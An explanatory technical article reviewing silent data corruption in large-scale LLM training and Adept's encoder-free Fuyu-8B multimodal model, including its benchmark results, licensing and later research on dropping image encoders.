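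Three months later, Google's *Gemini* (2023) report estimated that silent corruption would affect training every week or two. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found 18 such incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. On 10,000 GPUs, that is about one every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure such as a NaN, so the training curve usually looked normal. In 2025, Meta reported about one silent fault per thousand devices in its own data centres.

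*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the damage. The researchers obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption, paired each with a healthy one, and trained identical models on both. The errors distorted the gradients by at most 5.1% of their size. In training from scratch, the loss curves on the faulty machines looked identical to those on the healthy ones, but the models' parameters drifted apart.

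The drift itself did little harm. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On most faulty machines it did about as well as on the healthy one, and its answers changed no more than they did when the researchers shuffled the training data differently. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in that task, and their models had time to recover. At least in fairly short runs on a single machine, silent errors are usually harmless but occasionally ruin the model. The experiments don't cover training that runs for months on thousands of GPUs.

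### How to test a machine

ByteDance's experience supports most of Adept's procedure but not its time limits. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from the company's training clusters. Their memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds all looked normal. In the paper's comparison, GPU Burn found only 20% of the defective GPUs, and a set of hardware diagnostic tools found 30%. In the other ByteDance study, the vendor's tests took hours and caught two of eight faulty machines.

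Some faults appear too rarely for a test of 1,000 or even 10,000 seconds to catch. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a known faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Adept's rule probably reflects how its engineers looked for faults, since a team that tests for a few hours will mostly find faults that appear within a few hours. The test is still a reasonable first screen, but passing it doesn't show that a machine is healthy.

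The post's advice to retest machines regularly has held up better. Only a quarter of the faults at ByteDance appeared in testing before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. The researchers attributed this to wear in the chips' circuits.

Many faults also depend on the exact operation and the size of the numbers. Adept's test used a real training job, which is better than a generic stress test, but running it on one machine changes the computation. ByteDance's system, SDCHunter, replays the original job with the same data and checkpoint. It divides the copies of the model into two groups, gives both groups the same data, and compares short fingerprints of the numbers passed between stages of the model. A mismatch shows which part of the cluster to remove, and training can resume within an hour. Engineers then replay the step in more detail to find the faulty GPU.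 SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents by the time Zheng and colleagues published their paper.

Meta's engineers use a binary search, running short training jobs on smaller and smaller groups of machines until they isolate the fault. Meta acknowledged that this depends on reproducing the error, which isn't always possible.

The part of the post about deterministic training has held up best. Zheng and colleagues found that deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and reduced debugging time by 70%. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Meituan, describes enforcing it throughout training. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes a system that immediately repeats any suspicious step and compares checksums from each device. Google was already using deterministic replay for the first Gemini models, so Adept can't be credited with this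 trend.

### Catching errors in the gradients

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that Adept's checksums do not address errors in the gradient calculation, as Elsen and his co-authors had already said. This is a large gap because nearly all the arithmetic in training happens in that calculation.

Their hope that a faulty machine would eventually fail a checksum comparison is also doubtful for some faults. One GPU in Lei and colleagues' study made errors only when its matrix units multiplied matrices. Common optimisers update the parameters without multiplying matrices, so a chip like this could corrupt gradients indefinitely without failing the comparison.

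Lei and colleagues closed much of the gap with an idea from one of the Adept post's footnotes. To save memory, some training programs discard intermediate results after making a prediction, then recompute them for the gradients. The two results should be identical, so a program can check for miscalculations by comparing them, with little extra computation. Elsen and his co-authors thought this technique was going out of fashion because it slows training. ByteDance still used it, and comparing the results caught 12 of its 18 incidents. The check also works without a second copy of the parameters.

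The other six came from checks on the arithmetic itself. For matrices *A* and *B* and a column of ones, written **1**, the rules of multiplication require that

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

The right-hand side takes much less computation than the full product, so a program can use it to check the product's row sums. Ma and colleagues had tried checksums on matrix multiplications and found them unreliable. Lei and colleagues found that rounding the results to 16 bits hid the errors, so they computed the sums from the 32-bit values that the chip holds before rounding. Their checks slowed training on about 10,000 GPUs by only 0.86%, partly because they tested just a sample of the multiplications.

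Altenbernd and colleagues instead looked for errors large enough to do damage. They deliberately flipped bits during matrix multiplications on one GPU while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in a number's exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, measurably affected the loss, and errors in computing the gradients did far more harm than errors in making the prediction. Gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large gradients, helped, as Adept had suggested it might. Without it, a single corrupted gradient could stop the model from learning. But when a gradient became infinite, clipping reduced every gradient to zero and wasted that step's work.

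Altenbernd and colleagues' detector checks for sudden jumps in the size of the parameter updates and repeats the training step when it finds one. For the smallest model, the injected errors raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.50. The detector added about 1% to the running time. However, the researchers switched the fault off during each repeat, whereas a defective chip might make the error again.

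A detector that looks for large jumps may also miss lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into two models of under 140 million parameters. Among the errors injected while the models computed their predictions, those in attention's queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end. Xia and colleagues therefore compute the queries and keys twice. Their full set of protections added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time, which is a lot of extra time if serious errors are rare.

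### Chips that tolerate errors

Elsen and his co-authors ended by proposing that chip designers accept some errors, because a circuit that is allowed to be wrong occasionally can use less power or run faster. The idea was not new, but they knew of no chip for neural networks that used it. They suggested designing such chips together with training methods that tolerate the errors.

Researchers have since tried versions of this by lowering a chip's voltage, which saves power but causes errors. *GAVINA* (2025) presented a design that lowers the voltage for only part of each calculation and protects the most important bits. In simulation, it was up to 1.95 times as energy-efficient. The design is for running neural networks rather than training them, which is harder because errors can accumulate.

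*Faults That Fortify* (2026) trained image-recognition networks on a GPU at reduced voltage. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa, which holds a number's digits, and few were in the exponent. This fits Altenbernd and colleagues' finding that only exponent errors measurably affected training. A useful error-tolerant chip might therefore protect its exponents and let the last digits vary. But Adept's main test for a faulty machine would not work on such chips, because two healthy ones would no longer give identical answers.

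## Making a model read a screen: Fuyu-8B

Persimmon-8B could only read text. According to Rodriguez's (2023) summary in *Meet Fuyu-8B*, Adept reasoned that an agent for office work also has to see the screen, because it must use the same menus and buttons as a person in the many business programs without a complete API. The company also wanted its agent to read the charts, slides and PDFs in which office workers keep information.

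An agent can sometimes use the text behind a page instead, such as a website's HTML. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists the drawbacks: phone and desktop apps often don't expose this text, and it is long, leaves out icons and layout, and differs in format between platforms. ACT-1 had depended on a browser extension's rendering of each page. Adept (2023) later gave Bing Maps as an example of a site where HTML is not enough, because the site draws its map on a canvas that other programs struggle to manipulate.

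Rohan Bavishi, Elsen and five colleagues released Fuyu-8B, Adept's first public model that takes in images, on 17 October 2023.

### Image patches as tokens

Most 2023 models that accepted images had two networks. An image encoder turned the picture into embeddings, and a language model received them through a connecting layer. Developers usually trained the encoder first, often by teaching it to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. They then trained the two networks together, deciding at each stage which weights to freeze, and some added another stage for high-resolution images. To build a bigger model, they also had to decide how much to enlarge each network.

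These encoders typically accepted only one image size. Alibaba's Qwen-VL took images of 448 × 448 pixels. Shrinking a screenshot from 1,920 pixels wide to 448 leaves a 16-pixel icon less than four pixels wide.

Fuyu-8B has no image encoder. It is the same transformer as Persimmon-8B with one extra matrix. The program cuts an image into square patches, which measure 30 pixels on each side in the released configuration, according to Hugging Face's *Fuyu* documentation. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch is a list *p* of 2,700 numbers. The matrix *W* turns this list into an embedding *e* of 4,096 numbers, the same length as a text embedding:

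$$e = Wp, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{4096 \times 2700}$$

The matrix has about 11 million weights, roughly 0.1% of the model. Its output goes straight into the transformer's first layer.

According to Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card*, the patches enter row by row, from left to right, and a special newline token marks the end of each row. The transformer needs this marker because it receives the image as one long sequence, and the distance between a patch and the one directly below it depends on the image's width. That distance is 65 positions in an image 1,920 pixels wide and 33 in an image half as wide. Because the newlines indicate the length of a row, Adept could train the model on images of different sizes without a separate high-resolution stage.

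A screen of 1920 × 1080 pixels, the default target size in the released software, gives 64 × 36 = 2,304 patches. With 36 newlines, that makes 2,340 tokens, or 14% of Fuyu's 16,384-token context. Seven such screens would leave room for only four tokens of text, so an agent could keep at most six in context along with its instructions. A 4K screen has four times as many pixels and takes 9,288 tokens, so only one fits. The context length therefore limits image resolution, although Adept advertised support for "arbitrary image resolutions".

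Attention covers only earlier tokens, so the model processes the top of a screen without any information from the bottom, though text that follows the image can draw on all of it. This restriction seems to do little harm. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026) compared models without encoders that did and did not let image patches attend to each other in both directions. Two-way attention reduced the computation needed to reach a given loss on image-and-text data by about 1%, though the reduction grew with scale.

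### Scores on standard image tests

Adept tested Fuyu-8B on four common benchmarks, which it said were not the model's focus. VQAv2 and OKVQA consist of questions about photographs, and OKVQA's also require outside knowledge. COCO Captions measures how closely a model's captions match human-written ones, and its score can exceed 100. AI2D tests understanding of diagrams. LLaVA 1.5 is an open research model, PaLI-X and PaLM-E are Google models, and Fuyu-Medium is a larger Adept model.

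| Model | VQAv2 | OKVQA | COCO Captions | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuyu-8B | 74.2 | 60.6 | 141 | 64.5 |
| Fuyu-Medium | 77.4 | 63.1 | 138 | 73.7 |
| Qwen-VL (10B) | 79.5 | 58.6 | – | 62.3 |
| PaLM-E (12B) | 76.2 | 55.5 | 135 | – |
| LLaVA 1.5 (13.5B) | 80 | – | – | – |
| PaLI-X (55B) | 86.1 | 66.1 | 149 | 81.2 |
| PaLM-E (562B) | 80.0 | 66.1 | 138 | – |

Fuyu-8B performed well for such a simple design. It came last on VQAv2 but narrowly beat the slightly larger Qwen-VL on OKVQA and AI2D. It also beat the largest PaLM-E, which is nearly 70 times its size, at captioning images.

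Bavishi, Elsen and their co-authors complained that the tests penalised correct answers. Data Phoenix's *Adept is open sourcing its small multimodal model Fuyu-8B* describes two of their examples. Shown a picture of a bear playing a snare drum, Fuyu answered "snare" and received no credit because the reference answer was "drum". It also lost points for correctly naming Big Ben in a night-time photograph, because none of the reference captions mentioned it.

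The complaint is fair, and the caption scores support it, since Fuyu-Medium scored below the smaller Fuyu-8B but is unlikely to be worse at describing pictures. However, every model was scored against the same reference answers, so flawed answers alone don't explain why Fuyu-8B scored below all its competitors on VQAv2.

### Finding the right button

None of these tests measures whether a model can use a computer. Cheng and colleagues built ScreenSpot to test one necessary skill, locating the right element on a screen. It has over 600 screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites, and more than 1,200 instructions. The model must name a point to click, and the answer counts as correct if the point falls inside the target's box. These were some of the results, in per cent:

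| Target | GPT-4V | Fuyu-8B | CogAgent (18B) | SeeClick (9.6B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone text | 22.6 | 41.0 | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| Desktop text | 20.2 | 33.0 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| Web text | 9.2 | 33.9 | 70.4 | 55.7 |
| Phone icons | 24.5 | 1.3 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Desktop icons | 11.8 | 3.6 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| Web icons | 8.8 | 4.4 | 28.6 | 32.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 19.5 | 47.4 | 53.4 |

Fuyu-8B beat OpenAI's GPT-4V on average, but it found only about a third of the text targets and almost none of the icons, too few for a useful agent. It did even worse on a later test of Windows screens, scoring 9.4% in *WinClick* (2025).

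Fuyu-8B's weakness with icons may come from its training. Rodriguez described two exercises Adept used to train its internal models. In one, the model receives a box on the screen and returns the text inside it, and in the other it receives the text and returns the box. If Fuyu-8B had any of this training, it would have learned where words are but not that a magnifying glass icon means "search".

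SeeClick's result weakens the case for Adept's emphasis on resolution. Cheng and colleagues built it from Qwen-VL, which has the kind of fixed-size encoder that Adept designed Fuyu to avoid. Qwen-VL scored 5.2% without further training and 53.4% after training on a million examples, including elements from about 300,000 web pages, even though the images were only 448 pixels wide. The right training data mattered far more than high resolution. Resolution probably mattered somewhat, since Cheng and colleagues partly blamed it for SeeClick scoring lower than CogAgent on web text.

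SeeClick did support Adept's more basic bet that an agent could work from pixels alone. On 45 simple web tasks, it succeeded 73.6% of the time using only screenshots. A system that also read the HTML succeeded 65.5% of the time when trained on the same number of examples. With over a hundred times as many examples, that system reached 86.1%.

ScreenSpot is now nearly solved. *Seg2Click* (2026) reports 92.06% for a nine-billion-parameter model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder test built from professional software, the same model scored 55.22%. An eight-billion-parameter model in *ConClick* (2026) scored 66.03%, and 72.36% with an extra processing step. Many ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots are larger than 4K, and *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (2025) notes that shrinking them to fit an image encoder loses a lot of detail. So Adept was right to worry about resolution. But ConClick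 starts from Qwen3-VL, which has an image encoder, so a model with an encoder can still score well.

### What Adept released and what it kept

Adept described Fuyu-8B as "a small version of the multimodal model that powers our product". It recommended the model for its simplicity, speed and suitability for agents, and looked forward to seeing what others would build with it. The model card restricts Fuyu-8B to research and suggests computer control as a possible research topic. The card also includes the same "raw model release" notice as Persimmon's announcement.

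Adept kept private the abilities that its product most depended on. Its internal models could reliably read text in high-resolution images, locate text and interface elements precisely, and answer questions about interfaces. The announcement did not clearly distinguish these models from the public one. In a passage Clark quoted in *Import AI 345*, Adept listed questions about interfaces and "fine-grained localization on screen images" among the things Fuyu could do. The ScreenSpot scores suggest that the public version did not do this localization well. Adept's Hugging Face page lists only Fuyu-8B and the two Persimmon models, with no datasets, so Fuyu-Medium stayed private too.

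The licence was also stricter than Persimmon's. Adept announced, "We're open-sourcing Fuyu-8B", but chose a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, which open-source software must allow under the usual definition. "Open weights for research" would have been accurate. The model's page at first gave the licence only as "cc", which could mean any Creative Commons licence. Two days after the release, osanseviero (2023), a member of Hugging Face's staff, submitted a correction, *Fix license*, which Adept accepted. Data Phoenix still told its readers that the licence permitted all uses.

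A non-commercial licence gives outside developers little reason to improve a model, because they can't sell the result. They had done far more with Meta's Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially. Adept could learn from any improvements that outsiders published, but the licence gave it no automatic right to use their modified versions in its product. The licence covered the weights but not the design, which is simple enough for another company to copy. A startup building a computer-using agent would still have had to train its own model, and Adept may have wanted that.

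### Scaling up to Fuyu-Heavy

Three weeks after the release, Adept opened a public trial of Workflows, a tool that learned repetitive web tasks from a user. It ran on ACT-2, a model Adept had fine-tuned from the Fuyu family to read the screen as pixels and act through coordinates and keystrokes. Adept reported over 95% reliability for business customers whose workflows it had helped set up, but warned other users that the tool often needed careful prompting. Adept also kept a human supervising the agent.

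In January 2024 Adept (2024) announced Fuyu-Heavy, a larger version of the design, and described the difficulties of building it. Images used up memory and strained the systems that supplied training data. Keeping image coordinates consistent between training and use was also tricky. Training was unstable, so Adept "substantially" changed both the architecture and the training procedure. Good image data was scarce, so the company collected, selected and created its own. It also had to balance text and images, since training on one can make the model worse at the other.

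On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, Fuyu-Heavy scored 48.3%, compared with 47.9% for Google's Gemini Pro and 59.4% for Gemini Ultra. It beat Gemini Ultra on AI2D by 81.2 to 79.5. On the text tests, it led Gemini Pro by 0.3 points on MMLU but trailed on the other three by as much as 9.7 points, so "roughly on par" is a generous description.

Adept called Fuyu-Heavy the world's third most capable multimodal model, behind two from OpenAI and Google that it said were "10-20 times bigger". Neither company had published its model's size, so outsiders could not check the comparison. Adept also called interface understanding the model's "killer feature" but demonstrated it only with a video. A score on a test like ScreenSpot would have been better evidence that the model could operate computers than another point on MMMU.

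### Whether to drop the image encoder

Fuyu-8B was one of the first models to work without an image encoder, according to *ELF* (2026), and others have since taken up the idea. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 12B has no image encoder, and Hugging Face's *Train Your Own Encoder-Free VLM in $100* (2026) is a guide to building a small model without one.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that when models were trained from scratch, feeding images directly into the main transformer, as Adept did, worked better than using a separate encoder in a model of the same total size. But developers rarely need to start from scratch, because they can download a trained encoder. In the paper's experiments with trained components, the direct design needed longer training to catch up.

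Chen and colleagues measured this disadvantage by training pairs of models at 11 sizes, giving one model in each pair a pretrained encoder, SigLIP 2. The two models in each pair performed almost identically on text. On images with text, the models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss at the largest budget tested. But their loss fell faster as computation increased, and the fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Training a model of Fuyu-8B's size with that much computation would take roughly 120 billion tokens, equivalent to about 50 million full screens. Adept did not publish how much image data it used.

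That estimate is an average and is too optimistic for Adept's purposes. Chen and colleagues predicted that the crossing would come early for science and mathematics questions, where the images are often simple, and considerably later for screenshots and for reading text in images. Training a small model past the Chinchilla ratio, as Adept did with Persimmon, also delays the crossing.

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, looked at what the models without an encoder were failing to learn. A model can get better at predicting the text that accompanies an image without using the image at all, just by learning what such text usually says. Ge and colleagues therefore measured the loss with the real image, with its patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image in its place. The harm done by shuffling shows how much the model relies on the arrangement of the patches, which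 it needs for reading:

$$\text{layout information} = L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{real}}$$

They trained small models on 40 billion tokens, using 32-pixel patches and a linear projection much like Fuyu's. For screenshots, giving the models the real image instead of a grey one reduced the loss by 52% with the SigLIP 2 encoder, but by only 3% without an encoder. When the models had to read numbers from documents, the real image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only two or three points without it.

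Smaller patches did not fix this, and neither did doubling the training on reading documents. In a shorter run, an encoder with the same architecture but random weights did not help, so the advantage came from the encoder's earlier training. Making the main model larger made little difference on most types of image. However, a model without an encoder can learn to read, given enough training. On the same documents, Gemma 4 12B and two other public models without encoders had 0.53 to 0.76 units of layout information, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders and at most 0.07 for the small models.

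By dropping the encoder, Adept therefore got a simpler design but gave up a head start that mattered a lot to a startup in 2023. A pretrained encoder helps most with screens and documents, which were what Adept cared about. The choice makes more sense for a developer with a very large budget. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) similarly reports that adding vision late in training gives better performance on images, but that this advantage shrinks as models grow. Adept's objection to fixed image sizes is also weaker now, because the SigLIP 2 encoder that Ge and colleagues used accepts images in their original proportions.

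Later models without encoders have also lost some of Fuyu's simplicity. *ELF* argues that the component connecting the image to the language model has become so complex that it resembles an encoder. *EVEv2* reports results that rival those of mainstream models with encoders, but its model uses separate weights for images and text inside a single transformer.
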